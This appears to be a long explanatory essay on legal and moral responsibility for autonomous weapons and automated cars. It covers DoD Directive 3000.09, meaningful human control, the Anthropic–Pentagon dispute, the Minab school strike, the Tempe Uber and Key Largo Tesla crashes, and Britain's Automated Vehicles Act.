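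The people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must use it "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Senior commanders must keep to the uses for which the weapon was designed, tested and approved. If the colonel's drones had passed their tests only in open desert, sending them into the mountains could have breached this duty even if they had hit only tanks.

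The directive covers all five requirements for a system that acts alone, some better than others:

| Requirement | What the directive asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Realistic tests before service, and further tests after changes | The acceptable rate of error |
| Robustness | Tests against countermeasures; AI that withstands attack and deception | Situations that no tester thought of |
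| Predictability | Limits on time and area; training in what the weapon can and cannot do | Which target the weapon will choose within those limits |
| Transparency | Technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain | What the victims may learn |
| Protection against misuse | Cybersecurity and safeguards against tampering | Use that the commander has wrongly authorised |

Transparency is the weakest of these for anyone who has to justify an attack afterwards. The directive provides for audits and data collection, but does not expressly require the weapon to record why it chose each target. A draft of the 2027 defence act would add that requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee wants weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and wants the Pentagon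 to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also write the senior review into law, so an administration could no longer drop it by rewriting its own policy. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### What a commander must have known

The directive assigns duties, but it does not determine whether a commander is criminally liable. Under the law of war's doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes their troops commit only if they had effective control over the troops, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

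Courts have disagreed about the second element. In 2001 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander had reason to know only if information was available to him that would have put him on notice, whether or not he had read it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, asks whether a military commander "should have known", which is easier to read as including a duty to find out. The United States is not a party to that treaty. The difference matters less for the colonel who failed to read the warning about fires, since the warning was available to her and would count against her under either standard.

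The commander would probably escape liability anyway, because the doctrine makes commanders liable for crimes that someone else commits. War crimes require a guilty state of mind, which a drone lacks, so there is no crime for which she could share liability. Schieman's comparison between a machine and an unfit soldier therefore works better in ethics than in criminal law. Steven Green committed murder, and the question was who else shared the blame, but nobody may have committed a crime when a drone mistakes a white sheet for a camouflage net.

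The other elements fit poorly too. A commander can hear rumours about a brutal platoon, talk to its sergeant and relieve him. With a drone, the warning signs may be in a statistical table she isn't trained to interpret, and an attack may be over before she can intervene. She cannot punish the drone, but she can ground it and have it repaired, which does more to prevent the next attack.

A prosecutor could still charge the colonel for her own conduct. The case is straightforward if she sent the drones to kill surrendering soldiers, or knew they would. Carelessness is usually not enough for a war crime, though a military court could convict her of neglecting her duty. Her state may also owe compensation if the attack broke the law of war, even if no officer is guilty.

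### Meaningful human control

Many governments prefer a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgment. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain's military rules refer to "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles include clear human responsibility. Diplomats can accept such phrases without settling what they require.

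In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more precisely by proposing two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

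A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but may fail both conditions, and a weapon could meet both without anyone approving its attacks. The colonel's drones failed the first condition during the surrender. Surrender is a decisive reason to hold fire, and the colonel would have treated it as one, but the drone's sensors misread the sheet, so its behaviour did not change. She may well have met the second condition, since she had studied the tests and publicly accepted responsibility.

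It is hard to decide how much tracking is enough. The drones had responded correctly in several hundred simulated surrenders, but no finite set of tests covers every reason a decent soldier would recognise. The tracking condition explains very well what went wrong, but an army using it as a test beforehand would face the same uncertainty as with "sufficient confidence". Tracing is easier to check, because an investigator can ask a named officer what she understood about the weapon.

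Some operations are too fast for human decisions, and others are so slow that nobody could stay alert throughout. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on autonomous systems, asks whether people could make the decision earlier and record it. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. Before deployment, and after careful deliberation, a commander would write an "advance control directive" authorising the system to take certain actions in certain circumstances.

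This requires more of the commander than "blank check" responsibility does, because she has to specify what she is authorising. An investigator could compare the drone's attack with the document and see whether it exceeded its authority. The medical analogy fails for the same reason as the comparison with research volunteers, which is that the people in the target area have not consented. The colonel's directive could establish who made the decision, but not that it was acceptable. The directive would also have needed to cover burning lorries, or at least to instruct the drones to hold fire whenever conditions differed from those in the tests.

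### Unpredictable weapons and machine records

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the body that promotes the law of war, thinks some weapons should be illegal however carefully a commander authorises them. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended banning the use of any autonomous weapon against people, and limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of other uses. The committee argues that the law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and that a commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects has no basis for either judgment.

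Others expect machines to improve accountability. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2010 that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor conduct on the battlefield and report violations. A drone can store its video, its position and the time of each decision, whereas a frightened soldier may misremember events or lie about them. The investigators in the colonel's case could hardly have learned of the white sheet without such data.

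A log helps people reconstruct an attack afterward, but the Red Cross is asking what the commander could foresee before it. A recording may also show that the software classified the sheet as a net without showing why. Records also don't address the Red Cross's ethical objection, which its legal adviser Georgia Hinds put to Al Jazeera in November 2026, that an algorithm would be determining who lives and dies.

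Governments discussed these issues in Geneva that month, at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and takes decisions only by consensus. Nearly 100 countries wanted swift, legally binding rules. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that compares press reports of the talks, reports that as a compromise the members will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. They chose that word because some countries rejected "negotiate", and the instrument may carry no legal obligations. Since any member can block the result, national policies such as Directive 3000.09 are likely to remain the main restraint for at least two years.

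### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract dispute over how the Pentagon could use them. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the most capable AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not reject such weapons in principle, and said they might prove important for national defence.

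Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that Anthropic accept any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Arms Control Association called the Pentagon's actions against the company unprecedented.

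The government can reasonably argue that commanders, unlike suppliers, answer to elected leaders, and that an army cannot plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw. Trump's June order requires contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. According to Mondaq's summary, the order also requires the AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

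But a weapon that could lawfully be used might still be too unreliable for a commander to defend using it. A weapon that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians at all would be unlawful, but one that usually could might not be. The developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, and its warning matters even if the army overrides it, because Sparrow held that an army takes on the risk once the manufacturer has warned it. After Anthropic's public statement, an American commander would find it hard to claim there was no reason to doubt a chatbot's fitness to choose targets.

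The Pentagon said in June that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But a revised targeting doctrine from April, which Bloomberg obtained, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that faster wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg report.

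### The school in Minab

A person's final approval does not guarantee that anyone can justify a strike. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV reports that the Pentagon announced an investigation.

By 26 November 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings on the attack on the school, so what went wrong is known only from the press. Newsweek reported that month, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the attack on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

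Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web).

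If these accounts are right, the strike was not autonomous, because a person approved it and, at least formally, could have stopped it. But a thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many people may have worked on the targets at once and spent much longer on each, so this rate does not show that anyone approved the strike on the school carelessly. It does make it important to know how long the approving officer had and what the officer could see.

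That officer might truthfully answer that the file showed part of a naval base. The analysts might say they had passed on newer information, and Palantir might say its software displayed the data it received. Each answer could be correct and still leave the families without an explanation. To connect these answers, an investigator would need to know when the images were taken, what warnings were given, who saw them, and any recommendations the software made. The armed forces hold much of that evidence and are also investigating themselves. Almost nine months after the war began, the public still had no official account.

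Directive 3000.09 would not necessarily have helped. It excludes systems that are not weapons, and a weapon that strikes only targets an operator has selected needs no senior review, even if software proposed the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours treating software that connects finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update of the definitions. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this extension a "big change". Congress had not passed the act by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National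 Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

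## Human drivers supervising automated cars

A person supervising an automated car doesn't have to act until the car makes a mistake, and then may have only two or three seconds. The officer who approved the strike on the school in Minab, by contrast, had to act before anything could happen. The driver is on the loop, so in theory can still stop the car, and keeps the responsibilities of an ordinary motorist while doing little of the driving. Two fatal crashes, one in Arizona and one in Florida, show how this arrangement can fail.

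### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. In the driver's seat sat Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is the federal board that investigates transport accidents, and it does not assign legal blame. Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

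| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
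| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no known direction. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only after steadily tracking someone as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew about the hazard but left its drivers to watch for jaywalkers. It trained them to do so using motorised dummies on a closed course, and drivers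 said they met jaywalkers routinely.

Uber had also left emergency braking to the human driver. To avoid braking violently at false alarms, its software waited a second whenever preventing a crash would take more than about 0.7 g of braking, and it did not warn the driver during that second. If the crash could not be avoided within that limit after that second, the software did not brake hard just to soften the impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had disabled it because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test the car also either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

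Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she had looked towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, and named Vasquez's failure to watch as the probable cause.

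The board also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes. Until the autumn of 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed every driver, and although supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance a few months earlier. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

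### One conviction

The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked a neighbouring county to decide whether to charge the company. The county attorney there replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons. She may have had good ones, since poor management is not usually a crime, but Herzberg's family could not learn them from the letter.

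The case against Vasquez went back to local prosecutors, who charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone beside her. They also argued that once Uber sent her out without a colleague, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

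Vasquez could explain very little of what happened. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no such use. She could not explain why the software mistook a woman for a vehicle or why it waited before braking. The public knows the reasons because Uber gave its data to the NTSB, which is a much better result than in Minab. But the driver was held criminally liable, although the explanation came from the investigators and the company.

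### Why people stop watching

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine badly after coming to trust it. Researchers have found the effect in air traffic control, aviation and simulated factories, and the board had seen it in the grounding of a passenger ship. It gets worse as failures become rarer. A driver who has to correct the car every mile stays alert, but Vasquez had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. People therefore supervise an automated car less reliably as it improves, and they may become unable to supervise it adequately long before it can drive safely on its own.

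Streaming a show is a worse lapse than letting the mind wander, so her case is weak evidence about drivers who try to do the job properly. An experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), provides better evidence. On a test track, drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the drivers had to intervene to avoid it. Although reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the obstacle but did not grasp that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

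Drivers might do better on a public road, since people on a test track don't expect researchers to let them come to harm. But the experiment shows that a driver can obey every instruction and still fail. It also casts doubt on checks that measure only where drivers look or whether they are holding the wheel. People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another face a similar difficulty.

### Autopilot at Key Largo

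On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 5. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides, aged 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

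The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor used its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a message on the display, but McGee was looking at the floor. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

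The estate and Angulo argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways. Tesla let people use it on roads like this one, although the owner's manual said Autopilot's steering function was only for highways. The system measured attention by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. The car's emergency braking responded only to objects in its own lane. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The federal road safety regulator had found that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive.

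The plaintiffs also had the car's records, which showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months, some less than ten minutes apart. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

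Tesla (2025) gave its fullest defense in a motion after the trial, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash by speeding, looking away and overriding the cruise control with his foot. It said that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that none had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted. Tesla added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so large verdicts would discourage manufacturers from offering them.

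The evidence gave Tesla some support. McGee had told the emergency operator at once that he wasn't looking. He accepted that watching the road was his job, and he knew that the car would not stop for signs. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers, and that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But Tesla's point about the accelerator doesn't explain why a driver with 23 strikeouts could still switch the system on. Cummings thought that the measures from Tesla's later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because they would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot by then.

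McGee could explain his own conduct more easily than Vasquez could, but he could not explain what the car did. Six years after the crash, the two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding or destroying data from the car. According to Tesla's motion, the judge found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case.

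### How the jury divided the fault

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She also thought that drivers might struggle to get the warnings from a manual on a touchscreen. She dismissed the claims that Tesla had built this particular car badly or negligently misrepresented it.

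On 1 August the jury found Tesla 33% to blame, Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported, which left 67% to McGee. He had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to CBT News, the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums are Tesla's share of losses the jury valued at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the total.

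Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (brief summarised in Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), and no ruling seems to have followed by early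 December.

The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned than the finding of fault. Florida law reserves them for conduct close to manslaughter, and a state appeals court refused them in 2025 in another Autopilot case, on a record that Tesla calls materially identical. If the Eleventh Circuit removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe the victims more than $42 million for a crash that was mostly the driver's fault.

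It probably mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla blameless. A driver who misuses Autopilot has chosen to do so, but Benavides and Angulo, like the cyclist whom the epileptic driver injured, had no say in how the car was driven.

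### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can absorb blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, responsibility falls on the nearest operator, who had limited control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry, writes in its summary of her work that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense, and that this can happen by accident or by intention.

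The Tempe case fits this description in one respect. Several of Uber's decisions contributed to Herzberg's death, and only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was convicted of a crime. But Vasquez had more than limited control, because she would probably have had time to stop if she had been watching the road. The idea would apply better to a driver who was watching but reacted too slowly, like the 21 drivers on the test track. Such a driver would have received the same alarm a fifth of a second before the impact, and might have faced the same charge despite being far less at fault. The Florida jury was able to put only part of the blame on the driver because a civil jury may divide fault by percentages, while the Arizona prosecutors had to decide separately whether to charge each party.

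One objection to Elish is that these drivers knew what they had agreed to do. Vasquez had three weeks of training, was paid to stay attentive and knew that using a phone at the wheel could lead to dismissal. McGee saw a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel each time he switched on the automated steering. Nobody forced either of them to look away, and a driver who could shift the blame to the manufacturer would have less reason to be careful. These are good reasons to blame Vasquez for watching the show and McGee for reaching for his phone.

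By agreeing to supervise their cars, Vasquez and McGee did not necessarily accept responsibility for everything else that went wrong. Vasquez agreed to watch the road, but Uber decided that nobody would sit beside her and that the Volvo's automatic emergency braking would stay off. McGee agreed to stay alert, but he believed that the car would stop for parked vehicles, which made staying alert seem less urgent. Promising to concentrate does not enable anyone to concentrate for hours on a machine that almost never fails. A company that relies on such a promise, knowing how badly people keep it, has to justify doing so.

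In Tempe, the third premise, about choosing to give up the chance to stop the system, describes Uber better than Vasquez. The company removed two safeguards that could have stopped the car and kept a human formally in charge. Naming her as the responsible person did not give her more warning, better brakes or a second person to watch the road.

Uber could have provided all of these before the crash, and it did so afterward. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car carried two people and the Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. Uber also rewrote the software to track an object's past positions and allow for jaywalkers. When its engineers simulated the crash with the new version, the car began braking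 more than four seconds before the point of impact and did not hit Herzberg. Britain has gone further, with a law that gives the person in a self-driving car immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives.

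## Britain's law on self-driving vehicles

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the drivers in Tempe and Key Largo would have been in a very different legal position if their cars had qualified as self-driving. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence if the car runs a red light or hits a cyclist, and a company answers for the driving instead. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but its main provisions are not yet in force, so anyone using driver assistance in Britain must still watch the road.

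### The self-driving test

The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the "self-driving test". To pass, it must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

Tesla's Autopilot would fail this test however well it steered, because it needs a driver who watches the road. A manufacturer may still sell such a system as driver assistance, but the driver then gets no immunity. The Act prevents a company from claiming that its car drives itself while relying on someone to correct the car's mistakes, but it does not solve the problem of people who stop paying attention.

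"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A vehicle might pass the test on motorways in dry weather but fail it in a town, so each authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, much as the colonel limited her drones to one stretch of road.

### The company that answers for the driving

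Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The government names this company in a public register. It could be the manufacturer or the software developer, provided it is reputable, financially sound and competent.

The arrangement resembles the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed for robots, because someone must publicly accept responsibility before the machine may operate, but the penalties are milder. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government can order the company to make changes, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and it can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government does not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless. This is a kind of strict liability, but without a criminal conviction,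 so Kiener's objection about disgracing people who did nothing wrong is weaker here.

Companies and their staff can still face prosecution over safety information. Giving the government false safety information, or failing to supply what it requires, can lead to up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of accident, and such an accident then kills or seriously injures someone. The company may have to nominate an individual to be responsible for its information. That person must consent, and can then be guilty of the company's offence, but has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions.

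### The person in the driving seat

Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is a person who could take control of the car but is letting it drive itself. Her immunity covers offences that arise from the way the car drives. It also covers the moments after she takes over, if the car had already created the danger and she drives as well as a careful and competent driver would.

In other respects the law treats the user-in-charge as the driver, so she must be licensed and sober. She is responsible for unpaid tolls, and for a badly parked car if she chooses to leave it. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to. She also commits an offence if, when she switched the self-driving feature on, it would have been obvious to a careful user that the car's condition made using it dangerous. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is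 life imprisonment.

These limits match the theory of Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke quite closely. They hold users responsible for using a machine but not for everything it does. The user-in-charge made the choice described in the argument's third premise, but the Act does not make her criminally liable for everything the car does.

She must also take control when the car issues a "transition demand", which must be perceptible to her even if she has a disability. The car must give her enough time to prepare and take over, drive safely in the meantime, and alert her when the time is up. If she doesn't respond, the car must deal with that safely too. Her immunity ends with the transition period, whether or not she has taken control, but she is not liable for an offence that results from the car not dealing safely with her failure to respond.

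An alarm a fifth of a second before impact, like the one in Tempe, would clearly not have been enough warning. But the Act sets no minimum number of seconds, and someone who has been reading for an hour may need much longer than someone who is watching the road. A clear demand to take over should at least help people like those in Victor's experiment, who saw an obstacle and expected the car to deal with it.

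If prosecutors charge the user, she has to prove that the car was driving itself at the time and that any transition period had not ended. The best evidence is likely to be the car's data, which she may need the company's help to obtain and interpret.

Some journeys, such as a ride in the back of a driverless taxi, will have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator must oversee these journeys and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. This operator is a deployer and the self-driving entity will usually be a developer, but one company could be both. Running a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is an offence.

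### Insurers pay first

The compensation rules come from the *Automated vehicles* part of an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, including the person inside. The insurer must pay even if the vehicle only partly caused the accident, and the injured people do not have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

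Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist who has no lights, causing losses of £80,000, and a court finds the cyclist a quarter to blame. The insurer pays £60,000. It can then recover the money from anyone else legally liable to the cyclist, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective car. If nobody else is liable, the insurer bears the cost. Matthias's gap may remain for blame, but it no longer leaves the cyclist without compensation.

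The law makes exceptions for people who cause their own accidents. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened solely because that person negligently let the car drive itself at the wrong time. A policy can also exclude an insured person's own injuries if they made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay injured third parties, but it may reclaim the money from the person who caused the problem.

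This scheme would not have helped the victims in Key Largo, because a car that needs monitoring is not "driving itself". Where it does apply, victims don't have to prove a software fault in court before they receive anything, so compensation may come sooner. But a victim who has been paid has less reason to sue, and the crash may be less fully explained as a result. McGee's 23 strikeouts came to light through a lawsuit.

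### Careful and competent drivers

How safe is safe enough? The Act requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for better road safety overall. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*. Its ten principles cover some of the five requirements for a system that acts alone much better than others:

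| Requirement | What the draft principles ask for | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Obeying traffic law, keeping control, anticipating hazards, and interacting safely with other road users and emergency services | An acceptable rate of error |
| Robustness | Adapting to road and weather conditions; staying stable in unexpected events; suiting the territory | How much unfamiliarity a vehicle must handle |
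| Predictability | Behaving in ways other road users understand; driving autonomously only within design limits | The handover to a user-in-charge |
| Transparency | Nothing directly | Explainability, which the department leaves to other rules |
| Protection against misuse | Nothing directly | Cyber resilience, which it also leaves to other rules |

The remaining principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for everyone, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. A fleet that saved many motorists but endangered more cyclists would not satisfy it, even if total deaths fell.

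The draft requires self-driving vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, although the Act allows a higher standard. The department argues that this is already better than average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics consider it unambitious for machines that never get tired, while others doubt that manufacturers can meet it. Industry respondents say nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. The trade body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

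The department itself cites research that gives the critics some support. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than ordinary drivers. That makes matching a careful driver look like a modest target, though the research covers American roads and doesn't show how the cars compare with careful drivers.

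The law does not set a numerical safety standard. The department says that British fleets are too small to provide enough data for one, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles. A fleet that was exactly as safe would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of covering 30 million miles without one. A regulator would therefore need about 30 million crash-free miles to be 95% confident that a new fleet was no worse than careful drivers, and more if any crashes occurred. Crash statistics also come too late to help with the first authorisation.

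The department proposes to judge behaviour instead. Two government agencies have already adapted the assessment framework used by driving examiners, at first for pilot schemes. This is practical, but an examiner sees only a sample of situations. A car might brake perfectly for people at crossings yet be unable to anticipate someone crossing elsewhere, as Uber's was. Simulations and track tests can cover more such cases, but only if the people designing them think to include those cases.

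### Records and names

The principles leave out explainability, which would matter less if other rules guaranteed good records. The Act gives the government strong powers to obtain records by requiring companies to hand over information and produce staff for questioning. The government must also publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform. Separate rules apply to accident inspectors, who will look for causes without assigning blame, as the National Transportation Safety Board does in America. They may search premises and interview witnesses before the police do.

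Victims have weaker rights to information. The inspectors report to the transport secretary, and the Act leaves future regulations to determine how their reports are published and whether courts may use them. People who receive a company's data under the Act can commit an offence by passing it on without authority. A family could therefore receive compensation but know less than the government about why the car crashed.

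According to Mondaq's *The UK's automated vehicles (AV) regime is moving into its next phase* (2026), access to vehicle data remains one of insurers' main concerns, because they need to know whether a person or the system was in control. They also worry about cyber attacks and how liability will be divided between manufacturers, developers and fleet operators. The Act allows regulations that require companies to share data with insurers, but does not itself give insurers a right to it. Without the data, an insurer could pay a victim and then be unable to prove who should reimburse it.

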